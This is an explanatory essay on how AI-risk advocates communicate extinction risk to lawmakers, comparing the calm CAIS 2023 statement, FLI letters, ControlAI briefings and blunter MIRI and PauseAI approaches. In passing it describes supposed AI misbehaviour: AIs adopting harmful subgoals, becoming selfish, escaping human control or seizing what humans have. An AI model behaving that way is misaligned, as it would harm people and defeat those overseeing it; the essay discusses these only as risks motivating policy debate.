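# The case for calm, technocratic communication about AI risk

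## What do advocates of calm want, and why was the 2023 extinction statement one sentence long?

Hundreds of AI researchers, and the heads of several companies that build the most capable systems, have said publicly that advanced AI might cause human extinction. People in the field call this extinction risk, the main form of existential risk, or x-risk. Those who want governments to act on it disagree about how to raise it with officials.

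Advocates of calm want recognised experts to tell legislators about extinction risk in measured terms, present evidence, and make requests that a government could plausibly grant. They worry about the "doomer" label, a usually dismissive term for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause catastrophe. They argue that officials will treat the subject as a fringe obsession if it becomes known mainly for protest and visible fear. The researcher Anton Leicht, quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, wrote that a strategy of building popular support exposes reasonable organisations "to association with perceived crackpot protesters". Gabriel Alfour, who devised a lobbying plan for the campaign group ControlAI, takes nearly the opposite view. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), he argued that most policymakers have never heard of extinction risk, and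 that policy organisations care too much about respectability.

Two terms from political campaigning run through the dispute. The inside game is direct, often private work with officials, legislators and their staff. The outside game is public pressure through protest, petitions, media work and open campaigns. Charbel-Raphael Segerie, in *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026), described insiders as cautious with their language and content with incremental gains, while outsiders have more freedom to say what they believe. The two camps also treat the Overton window differently. This is the range of ideas that a politician can voice at a given time without seeming extreme: insiders mostly work within it, and outsiders try to move it. Five organisations come up repeatedly:

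- The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, does research and advocacy and published the extinction statement of 2023.
- CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, which Segerie directs, does about 70 per cent of its work through private memos and letters, each for a single policymaker.
- ControlAI briefs lawmakers, mainly in the United Kingdom, about extinction risk from superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks.
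- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the bluntest of the five. Its president, Nate Soares, co-wrote a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and defended that position on the podcast Clearer Thinking.
- PauseAI, a nonprofit active in more than 14 countries, organises marches and campaigns for a global pause in the development of the most advanced AI.

Segerie counts ControlAI, MIRI and PauseAI as outsiders, but he admits that a ControlAI briefing to a member of parliament is "insider-ish" and that the distinctions he draws do not always coincide.

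### Tone, content, demand and channel

A message has at least four properties that can vary separately. Tone is how it sounds, content is the claims in it, demand is what its authors ask for, and channel is how it reaches an audience. "Be more measured" could be advice about any of them, and people who give it do not always specify which.

| Example | Tone | Content | Demand | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
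| CAIS statement, May 2023 | Flat, a single declarative sentence | AI poses a risk of human extinction | Treat the risk as a global priority; no particular measure | Open letter, then the press |
| ControlAI briefing, from late 2024 | Courteous and conversational | AI poses a risk of human extinction | Publicly support binding regulation of the most powerful AI | Private meeting with a parliamentarian |
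| PauseAI march, February 2026 | Urgent and confrontational | AI poses a risk of human extinction | Company heads should publicly back a pause | Streets outside company offices, then the press |

Advocates of calm hardly change the content of the warning. Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser who led many of the ControlAI meetings, advises colleagues to smile, speak slowly and show interest in what the parliamentarian says. But she also insists, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, that advocates who believe humanity faces extinction help nobody by hiding that belief. A lawmaker who welcomes such a briefing but dislikes a march that makes the same claim must be reacting to something other than the claim about extinction.

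A group's tone doesn't show how much it is demanding, either. More than 300 people joined the London march, according to PauseAI (2026), and walked from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta. Their demand of company heads was fairly narrow. The event notice, PauseAI UK's *PauseAI x Pull the Plug*, specified support for a pause "in principle", on condition that every other developer paused too and that independent auditors checked compliance. A chief executive could agree to that and keep training models. ControlAI, which holds polite meetings, has gone further. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reported that the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill in the British parliament, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence.

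### Twenty-two words

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. David Krueger, a machine learning professor now at the University of Montreal, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated it. The entire text that people signed is one 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The last ten words indicate how high a priority this work should be.

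A short preamble gives two aims. One was to make the most severe risks easier to voice. Krueger told the committee that for most of his time in the field, extinction was a taboo topic, and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. The other aim was to create common knowledge, which requires each person to know a fact and to know that the others know it. A researcher who worries privately but assumes that colleagues do not has good reason to keep quiet, and that silence reinforces the same assumption among colleagues. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, described roughly this situation to the New York Times in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). He said that many people expressed concern privately, despite the misconception that there were only "a handful of doomers", and he called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders.

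A public list of names can break such a silence if the list is long and the names are hard to dismiss. A short statement makes such a list easier to assemble, because every extra clause gives somebody a reason to decline. Hendrycks told Roose that CAIS had not wanted a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because such a menu "dilutes the message". He also told Fortune that with a longer text "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). If, hypothetically, each of 30 proposals put off 5 per cent of willing signers, independently of the others, only about 21 per cent (0.95 to the thirtieth power) would still sign.

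The 2023 statement gave no probability of extinction, so a researcher who put the chance at 1 per cent could sign alongside one who put it at 50. It also gave no date, so signatories did not have to take a view on how soon dangerous systems would arrive.

The sentence also doesn't say how AI could cause extinction, although shortly before the launch CAIS had circulated an account of how Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, thought AI could threaten humanity. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) summarised his four routes: a malicious person gives an AI harmful instructions, designers specify a goal badly, an AI adopts harmful subgoals on the way to a harmless goal, or something like evolutionary pressure makes AIs selfish. A signer could believe in one of these and think the rest far-fetched.

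Leaving out policy probably did the most to let people who disagreed sign the same statement. Bengio had already called for a pause on larger models, and wanted to forbid AIs, for the time being, from pursuing goals in the real world. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, favoured licences for makers of the largest models and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both men signed despite these very different programmes. The Columbia Journalism Review also said the statement was short because the signers did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it.

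Governments already have agencies, budgets and treaties for pandemics and nuclear war, so the comparison meant an official could place AI in a familiar category without first mastering the technical argument. The word "alongside" puts AI in the same class of problem but leaves open whether the danger is equally large. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was worded less carefully and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". At least one signer, the security expert Bruce Schneier, had read the sentence more mildly. Two days after the launch, he wrote on his blog that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction, but that he thought it comparable to pandemics and nuclear war and worth taking seriously without panic.

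### Who signed, and what it committed them to

The organisers first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. Employees at the major laboratories then signed it too. CAIS confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by launch day, when American and European officials were meeting in Sweden and expected to discuss AI regulation.

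Hinton and Bengio headed the list. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who did not sign. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed. Because professors at Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology also signed, the concern looked less confined to Americans and computer scientists. Ted Lieu, a sitting member of the US Congress, signed too. Meta's leaders did not, as CAIS pointed out in its own press release. Neither did Elon Musk or Steve Wozniak, who had both signed an earlier letter calling for a pause.

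Because the statement was so broad, signing it committed nobody to anything. Meyer suspected that this was what attracted company heads, who could play up the power of their technology without endorsing any concrete step that might limit their options later. Altman's conduct that spring fits this suspicion. He had threatened to take OpenAI out of Europe over the European Union's draft AI law, then partly withdrew the threat. He could sign the CAIS sentence without changing his position on that law or any other. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pointed out that AI, unlike a tsunami, has makers who could slow down if they feel existential worry. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Goudarzi quotes, thought the story of AI as a monster was meant to distract from data theft, bias and pollution.

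Bender's charge of distraction fits the executives better than the professors, many of whom had no AI product to sell. The complaint about commitment is harder to answer. CAIS wanted to show that serious people were worried, and the single sentence did that well, but it included no next step for a legislator who was already persuaded.

### Two open letters that made demands

The Future of Life Institute, another American nonprofit, has twice organised letters of the kind that CAIS avoided. One of them, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks, audits, liability rules and public money for safety research.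 The institute's page shows 31,810 signatures, but few came from the leading laboratories.

The reaction bore out Hendrycks's fear about details. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The Future of Life Institute soon published *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) to explain that it did not want to halt all AI research, which the letter had already said. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz at first welcomed the letter but later wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he had been wrong. In his view it weakened the CAIS statement, and for years afterwards opponents used it to mock anyone who raised the dangers of advanced AI, including people who had never wanted a pause.

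In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried a shorter form. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public firmly supports it. The statement's site has shown 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's list of open letters gives the evidently later figure of 134,015. Bengio and Hinton signed again, this time alongside the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists no head of a leading AI company among the prominent signers.

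Even a single demand shifted the argument to how to implement it. The policy writer Dean Ball objected that any workable version of the prohibition would not be pleasant to sign, since enforcing it worldwide might require a global body with enormous power. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, had given a milder reading in the launch press release, calling the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The 2023 extinction statement, published two and a half years earlier, had proposed no prohibition, so there was none to interpret.

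The three texts also show that a statement's demands have little to do with how openly it names the danger. The word "extinction" does not appear in the body of the pause letter, and in the 2025 statement it appears in an introductory note, outside the text that people endorsed. The CAIS signers asked for the least, yet only they endorsed a text that contains the word. Advocates of calm can therefore cite the CAIS sentence as a model of restraint, for its dry wording, eminent signers and lack of demands, while advocates of plain speech can cite it because its signers openly named the outcome that researchers had been afraid to mention. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* opens with a paraphrase of the sentence before calling for binding regulation, and when PauseAI announced its march, it reminded the public that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all signed the CAIS statement.

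## Why should a measured approach win legislators' trust, and what do critics answer?

The three main arguments for a measured approach concern access to officials, the harm done by warnings that appear to fail, and the accuracy of what advocates come to believe and say.

### Access to officials is scarce

Segerie, who co-founded CeSIA, bases the access argument on his meetings with advisers in French ministries and at international bodies. He observes that perhaps three or four people in the executive branch matter for AI policy, and that they all know each other. An advocate will need to see them many times, and one bad meeting can end the relationship. Advocates should therefore earn these officials' trust before pressing the most alarming claims.

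He contrasts three ways to run a meeting. An advocate in "bazooka" mode delivers urgent talking points regardless of what the official needs. A "useful assistant" listens, learns what the official is working on that month, and sends a short note or makes an introduction, perhaps on a subject far from extinction risk. Weeks or months later, the official calls with a question closer to the assistant's real concern. By then the assistant has become a trusted advisor, and the official listens seriously to a warning about extinction.

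Segerie started out with the blunt "bazooka" approach himself, and still thinks it acceptable in a legislature, where there are hundreds of members to approach. Suppose a blunt first meeting ends one relationship in four. An advocate who met all 650 members of the House of Commons would keep nearly 490 relationships. An advocate who met four officials would have about a 32 per cent chance (0.75 to the fourth power) of keeping all four, and because the officials talk to each other, losing one could mean losing the rest.

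So the argument supports restraint with ministers' advisers much more than with legislators. Segerie would rather brief two or three people in the French executive than persuade the whole parliament, but he thinks ControlAI's focus on members of parliament makes sense in Britain, where backbenchers can force a government to act. The argument is somewhat stronger where a single legislator leads on the subject, because an advocate who alienates that person can't simply turn to another. Segerie's example is Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's AI safety law SB 53.

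Legislators' limited time is another reason for care. In *tlevin's shortform*, a 2024 thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, tlevin argued that busy policymakers judge proposals by signs of credibility and consensus, so one radical demand can make its author and the author's allies look unreasonable. tlevin preferred small reforms that make the next reform look normal, such as the reporting rules in President Biden's executive order on AI, which gave a government office legal authority to collect information about the most advanced models. But small gains can also be easy to reverse, as when President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

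One commenter in the thread had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings, and none mentioned radical ideas. The closest complaint was about visitors who couldn't understand why their proposal was moving slowly. tlevin replied that the more radical a proposal is, the better its author has to explain it. That seems right, but it concerns what advocates demand and how well they prepare, so a well-prepared advocate could meet the higher standard and still talk openly about extinction.

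### What insiders leave out

Segerie admits that an advisor who never says anything unwelcome risks becoming a sycophant. A commenter who works in the same French circles went further, arguing that trusted advisors have an incentive not to disturb anyone with new concerns, and that private work goes uncorrected because nobody outside can criticise it or see it fail. A poor briefing might damage the channel to officials for every other organisation without anyone finding out. The commenter still wanted private work, but wanted insiders to explain openly what they believe and why, so that officials would trust them for being right rather than for offering political cover.

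Segerie's most telling example of self-censorship is a joint submission to an international consultation, drafted by about ten civil society organisations that he says privately take catastrophic risk seriously. The final text names no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. The drafters wanted to gain access and feared that officials would dismiss the whole letter if it named a danger they disagreed with. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission, which did name the risks. But CeSIA has also removed the page about risks from its own website to look more institutional, which Segerie now considers a mistake.

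Each such omission may be a reasonable bet about one audience. But if most worried organisations make the same bet, an official who hears from all of them has no reason to think any of them fears extinction, and the one group that mentions it looks eccentric. CAIS hoped to break much the same silence in 2023.

It is hard to measure how common the problem is. Segerie's team searched the 1,534 submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance. About 7 per cent raised something like loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Fewer than 1 per cent explicitly discussed extinction or a comparable outcome. Segerie reads these low figures as self-censorship, but many of the organisations may not share the worry. The joint letter is better evidence of it, because he knew something of what its drafters thought in private.

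The letter could have named extinction and kept its formal, diplomatic tone. Segerie also suggests that organisations unwilling to name the danger should invite researchers who will. AI Safety Connect, which runs events alongside international AI summits, has arranged for officials to meet the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of doom at 99.999 per cent. Segerie reports that some of the officials came away shaken.

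### Crying wolf

In June 2023, shortly after the extinction statement, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, warned that the campaign might have succeeded too soon. He thought AI capable of causing extinction was most likely more than ten years away, perhaps 20 or 30, but scientists and politicians were staking their reputations on an urgent-sounding message. If by 2028 AI had brought benefits and ordinary harms but no catastrophe, the alarm of 2023 would start to look "a bit silly", and leaders would be harder to persuade just as the period of greatest danger began.

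He thought advocates could keep talking about extinction, but he wanted them to say that nobody knows when such AI will arrive, that it may well take more than a decade, and that work should start now because it could come sooner and the problems will take a long time to solve. He advised against gloating, since he suspected that most AI researchers still saw no serious, imminent danger, and he wanted a plan in case politicians who had spoken up were embarrassed. He also urged cooperation with researchers who study present harms such as bias, because they wanted many of the same things, including outside evaluation and licensing, and would probably seem to have been right in five years.

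One commenter replied that even if transformative AI were 20 or 30 years off, AI would be doing such impressive things by 2033 that few people would think the early warnings foolish. Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded that this was "plausible-to-likely" and a strong counter-argument. Another commenter expected that impressive, useful systems would instead make AI look harmless.

Events came closest to Ó hÉigeartaigh's scenario in late 2025. OpenAI had released GPT-5 that August after enormous publicity, and many users were disappointed. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* (2025), Obsolete's introduction to a set of interviews with AI safety experts, records the White House's reaction. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever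 humans can, "effectively proven wrong". Stuart Russell answered that the case for concern "isn't about imminence".

Russell's answer works for the CAIS statement, which gave no date. It also works for Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 forecast of 5 to 20 years, which cannot fail before 2043. But some forecasts did slip. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a critical post from late 2025, noted that the forecasting site Metaculus had moved its estimate for AGI from 2030 to 2033 within a year. The post also mocked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for predicting in March 2025 that AI would write 90 per cent of code within six months.

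That criticism now looks partly wrong. Anthropic said in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Anthropic reached the level Amodei had forecast about a year late, and his forecast was not limited to Anthropic, but he was right about the direction. An OpenAI model also disproved a mathematical conjecture of Paul Erdős that had stood since 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The commenter who expected impressive progress has turned out to be right well before 2033.

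Incidents have made warnings about AI risk less persuasive than one might expect. Segerie thinks Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities worried governments in 2026, may have raised political awareness of cyber risk more than all of civil society's work combined. But the ministerial staff he met were concerned only about cyberattacks, and some asked whether the whole thing was hype. He had to tell them that Anthropic was good at marketing but that the underlying trend was real.

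The old charge that warnings about AI are alarmist returned in September 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traced the new round of alarm to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The political scientist John Mueller (2026) responded in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* with a list of earlier prophecies of doom, including a prominent scholar's 1979 claim that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. Jones (2026), writing for the campaign group Pull the Plug in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complained that technology companies had been announcing imminent dangers for years and that none had come to pass.

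Much of this criticism concerns the speaker's motives rather than predicted dates that proved wrong. Jones argues that frightening predictions advertise the power of the product. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise treats extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed. Careful dates and a calm tone do not answer critics who distrust the speaker's motives. Advocates with no stake in an AI company are better placed to answer them.

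Even a well-calibrated estimate can look wrong to the public. If the risk over ten years is 10 per cent, as Hubinger estimates, humanity will most likely survive, and many people would then conclude that he was wrong, even though survival wouldn't show that. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims that AGI is near, warned of a similar problem in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, a "boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive".

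So far, though, the warnings haven't lost their audience. Segerie cites a count of 40 sitting members of the US Congress who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. The year Ó hÉigeartaigh named, 2028, is still to come. A LessWrong post, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, also picks that year as a time to take stock. It suggests that if the signs keep looking worse by then but no catastrophe has occurred, people in the field should consider whether their own emotional state needs attention before their AI strategy does. Ó hÉigeartaigh's main remedy, to be frank about uncertain dates, was sound advice in 2023 and still is. Advocates can follow it in any tone, because it changes only what they claim.

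### Accuracy

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that develops safety measures for AI companies to use. His *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025) argues that moderate advocacy is better for the advocate's own judgement than radical advocacy. By "radicals" he means people who campaign for costly restrictions on AI, such as PauseAI and MIRI, and by "moderates" he means people who, like him, look for cheap measures that companies might adopt. He spends much of his time trying to persuade staff at AI companies, who know the technology well and notice when he bluffs. They attack the weak parts of an argument and sometimes change his mind. He also has no need to go viral, form alliances with activists, or display confidence or emotion, and he can add every caveat he thinks an argument needs. He expects people who work this way to end up with more accurate beliefs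 than people who spend their days working out how to catch the attention of an uninformed audience.

Shlegeris says the advantage he describes does not prove that moderates have the better strategy. He has not settled on an overall view, and he is enthusiastic about many radical projects. He also agrees that moderates can grow too friendly towards AI companies, and he thinks that working inside one carries substantial risks to a person's judgement.

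For advocates trying to persuade legislators, the choice of audience matters more than these caveats. Shlegeris counts policymakers, like the general public, among the poorly informed audiences. A lawmaker who has never heard of superintelligence can't challenge a weak claim about it, however calmly the advocate makes it. Shlegeris grants that people seeking small changes in government get many of the benefits of a well-informed audience, because officials know their own institutions well and raise informed objections. Calm advocates can therefore expect legislators to correct many of their mistakes about whether a bill would work, but far fewer about whether AI could kill everyone.

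Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, replied under the post that the wish to sound moderate corrupts judgement. His examples came from the circle around Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. One report from 2020 gave a median date of about 2050 for AGI, and another put the risk of catastrophe at about 5 per cent. Both figures sounded sensible in that circle, but Yudkowsky considers them absurd in hindsight. In his view, moderates are "selected to believe nice-sounding moderate things". Other commenters corrected details in his account, and he accepted the corrections.

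The most direct answer to Yudkowsky was that a person can hold extreme beliefs and still choose moderate strategies. The commenter who made it described having political opinions far outside the Overton window while voting for whichever ordinary party seemed less bad at the time. This distinguishes beliefs from strategies, which Yudkowsky had not done. But someone who presents only modest claims at work, and hires colleagues comfortable doing the same, could slowly come to believe little else. The silence in Segerie's joint letter is the sort of habit that might cause this.

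Another commenter compared Shlegeris to a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. On this view, moderates get good feedback because they have chosen easier questions, such as which cheap safeguard a company might accept. Few audiences could correct an advocate's answer to the harder question of whether governments could stop a dangerous race.

### Courage, and lawmakers who have never heard the case

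In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares objected to caution because people are quick to detect shame. He argued that an advocate who seems embarrassed to believe that AI could kill everyone encourages listeners to treat the belief as embarrassing.

Softening the content also creates a mismatch between the proposal and the fear behind it. If people really believed that everyone was going to die, Soares asked, why would they propose annual safety reports, as he thinks California's failed bill SB 1047 more or less did? A politician who notices the mismatch may find it "fishy" and suspect a hidden motive, such as protecting large AI companies from new competitors. An advocate who has spoken only of bioweapons this year will also find it harder to say next year that humanity is on course to die. Soares recalls a dinner at which the other guests said only that AI might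 help Iran build a nuclear weapon. The elected official at the table replied that they worried about superintelligence wiping humanity out, perhaps starting within three years. This is a single anecdote, and Soares says he can't share all the details of such dinners, but it shows how a cautious guest can misjudge what an official is ready to hear.

None of this is an argument against a calm tone. Soares writes that by cowardice he means "the content, not the tone or demeanor", and he offers a courteous script for speaking to a senator, in which the speaker states their best understanding of the evidence, says that the senator need not agree, and offers to work together where their interests overlap. His point about shame does concern manner, but specifically an apologetic one. García Martínez's advice to be friendly in briefings and plain about extinction meets his standard.

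In a comment on Soares's essay, Shlegeris agreed that advocates should state their concerns plainly and without shame. But he objected to treating contested beliefs as obvious, because listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, or may feel unable to ask for reasons. He prefers to signal which claims he expects people to accept easily (for example, that AI is a huge deal) and which need more argument (for example, that an AI might try to take what humans have). Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to fake certainty or condescend.

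Hedging can also be honest. Another commenter, speaking for people who put the risk nearer 25 per cent than 90, said that some ways of stopping AI would leave the world much worse off, so calling for a stop without saying what kind would be dishonest. Soares's own test is whether speakers have named the core of the situation as they see it. People with real doubts pass that test by expressing them, but the groups behind the joint letter fail it if Segerie describes them correctly.

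To support his complaint about respectability, Alfour divides advocacy into four steps: getting attention, giving information, persuading, and prompting action. He says policy organisations act as though persuasion were the hard part, but he considers it the easiest because lawmakers already want to stay alive. He thinks most of them lack information, and he cites the 112 British lawmakers who have backed ControlAI's campaign as evidence that advocates can put the case to them directly. He shares the CAIS statement more often than any other document in this work.

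Segerie's experience partly supports him. Segerie roughly estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums had never had a basic conversation about these risks. But Dean Ball, who criticised the 2025 superintelligence statement, came away from an AI summit in Delhi with the impression that many officials knew about AGI and dismissed it, and that in global policy circles talk of powerful AI could seem impolite, or like an American imperial idea. More information may not persuade officials like these until they trust the person giving it.

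A commenter on Alfour's essay argued that information may be enough to get a lawmaker to sign a general statement, but that passing a law that stops companies making a great deal of money requires lawmakers to accept the worldview behind it. Alfour answered that he wants to build a sequence of public commitments, each harder and more important than the last. It is still unknown whether the early commitments lead to the later ones.

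Alfour also has a moral objection: he thinks it is dishonest to believe in extinction risk and work in AI policy without making that belief abundantly clear. Segerie thinks an advocate may sometimes hold back in a first meeting, for example to win a useful measure that does not depend on understanding catastrophic risk. But Segerie also says that the truth has to come out at some point, so the two disagree about how long an advocate may wait.

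Of Alfour's four steps, getting attention is the one where a calm tone might be a handicap. ControlAI reaches lawmakers by cold email and the public through advertisements. A lawmaker who has agreed to a meeting is already listening, so the advocate loses little by speaking calmly. But people who see an advertisement have not agreed to listen, and they can easily ignore a flat, carefully qualified sentence. The CAIS sentence overcame this problem with the names of its signatories, which most campaign groups cannot match.

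## How do lawmakers and the public respond to measured and to blunt messages?

Two advocates, Akash Wasil and García Martínez of ControlAI, have published detailed accounts of raising extinction risk with legislators' offices. Wasil raised it in Washington in 2023, and García Martínez raised it in Britain from late 2024. Both were courteous, but Wasil did not emphasize loss of control, while García Martínez asked lawmakers to endorse a statement about extinction.

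### Congressional staff in 2023

In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue with another LessWrong user, hath, Wasil describes holding 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June. He was working on projects at CAIS and had helped draft the extinction statement, which came out during his trip. Beforehand, he consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. Most people he asked in the field had never spoken to congressional staff, and one fairly prominent figure told him not to go.

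Wasil met busy people who were glad to have someone explain what a large language model was, though he had expected to hear that extinction sounded like science fiction. Some told him they already worried about something like Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, but few of them planned to do anything about it. Many seemed sincerely concerned about extinction and were pleased that someone else was working on it. In about 10 per cent of offices, staff said their member was very interested and might introduce a bill or help with one. Wasil counted roughly four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot and could help move legislation. He thinks finding such allies was probably most of what the trip achieved.

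In a typical meeting he introduced himself, said that he worked on global security risks from advanced AI, cited the CAIS statement after it was published, and paused for questions. He included loss of control in a longer list of threats but rarely made it his main point. Looking back, he would emphasise it more, though this is a judgement, since he never tried doing so. He also regretted having no draft legislation to give staff, who kept asking for it.

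Wasil also warns that staff are supposed to be kind to visitors and would not tell him if he had wasted their time, so he looked for actions, such as introductions to colleagues (and, in two cases, to members of Congress) or a request to comment on a draft. A commenter who had tried similar work in 2018 was more sceptical, and argued that the offices with the least power are the easiest to visit and employ many people skilled at seeming to listen.

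Wasil found his colleagues more nervous than the staff. He felt the culture among AI safety people in Washington discouraged him from saying plainly what he believed. He accepted that some of them would lose influence by being fully direct, but the strength of the pressure surprised him.

### Briefings in Britain

García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians by mid-May 2025. About a third sat in the House of Commons, about a third in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She asked them to publicly support a campaign that acknowledges extinction risk and calls for targeted regulation of the most advanced AI. One in three of those she met did so, although people had told ControlAI at the outset that lawmakers would never back such strong wording. The campaign later grew to 112 supporters, by Alfour's count.

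Her method relies heavily on other people's authority. She says that if she opened with "AI poses an extinction risk", the listener would ask how, and a policy adviser from a campaign group lacks the standing to answer convincingly. So she quotes the CAIS sentence and hands over the list of signatories. She says who Hinton and Bengio are, points out the heads of the AI companies, and lets the parliamentarian read the list. Some notice Bill Gates's name. She waits until after this to explain why such people are worried.

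Later in the meeting she can also quote Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, who said in a 2025 speech that loss of control "would be catastrophic". When a parliamentarian suspects company heads of hyping their products to attract investment, she points to academics who have no such financial interest and to employees who were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. She also brings press cuttings and a YouGov poll, commissioned by ControlAI, in which 87 per cent of the British public wanted developers to prove that systems were safe before release.

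She estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she spoke to were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and one parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any unacceptably dangerous system. These listeners needed basic explanations, and they would not have followed a campaigner who assumed more knowledge, whether the message was measured or blunt.

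Her results disprove the prediction that no lawmaker would sign a statement about extinction, but they are much weaker evidence that calm delivery works. Everyone she briefed had already agreed to a meeting, and ControlAI had no comparison group that heard an angrier version, or a milder one that left out extinction. Politicians also give up little by adding their names to a campaign, since it involves no vote against their party's wishes and no public money.

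### One veto and a set of book endorsements

Soares recounts in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that he and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, the Californian AI safety bill that the legislature passed and the governor vetoed. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to give the bill stronger powers. The drafters did not take this advice, and the legislature weakened the bill further. His friend, who had helped write it, thought the veto proved Soares wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a milder one might have become law.

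Soares thought the bill had not made its purpose clear. He quoted Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the existing technology companies. Soares took these remarks to show that politicians saw the bill as ordinary interference in a growing industry. Neither man had a vote on a California bill, so their remarks are poor evidence about why this one failed. Soares accepts that he and his friend had each found support for what they already believed, so the veto could not settle the matter.

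Soares considers the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* better evidence. Before publication, he and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 admitted that the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of the Overton window, but added that the success of bluntness in 2025 doesn't show that it would have worked in 2023.

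Other groups responded less warmly. Few of the celebrities the pair emailed without an introduction replied, and most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but when Soares wrote in mid-2025, none had been willing to do so in public.

By then, more than 20 British parliamentarians had publicly backed ControlAI's statement. García Martínez's gentler manner may not explain the difference, because the two requests differed in almost every other way. She asked for support for targeted regulation, while the book's title predicts that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. The politicians also worked in different countries, under different pressures from party and industry.

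### What moves the public

Experiments on ordinary citizens are larger and better controlled than these accounts. They show fairly consistently that warnings about extinction make people more worried, but that messages about other topics are more effective at getting them to act.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as bias. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms, which worried participants much more whichever headlines they saw. This is good evidence against the charge when it concerns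 public opinion, but it leaves open whether extinction could crowd out other subjects in a legislature, where committee time is limited.

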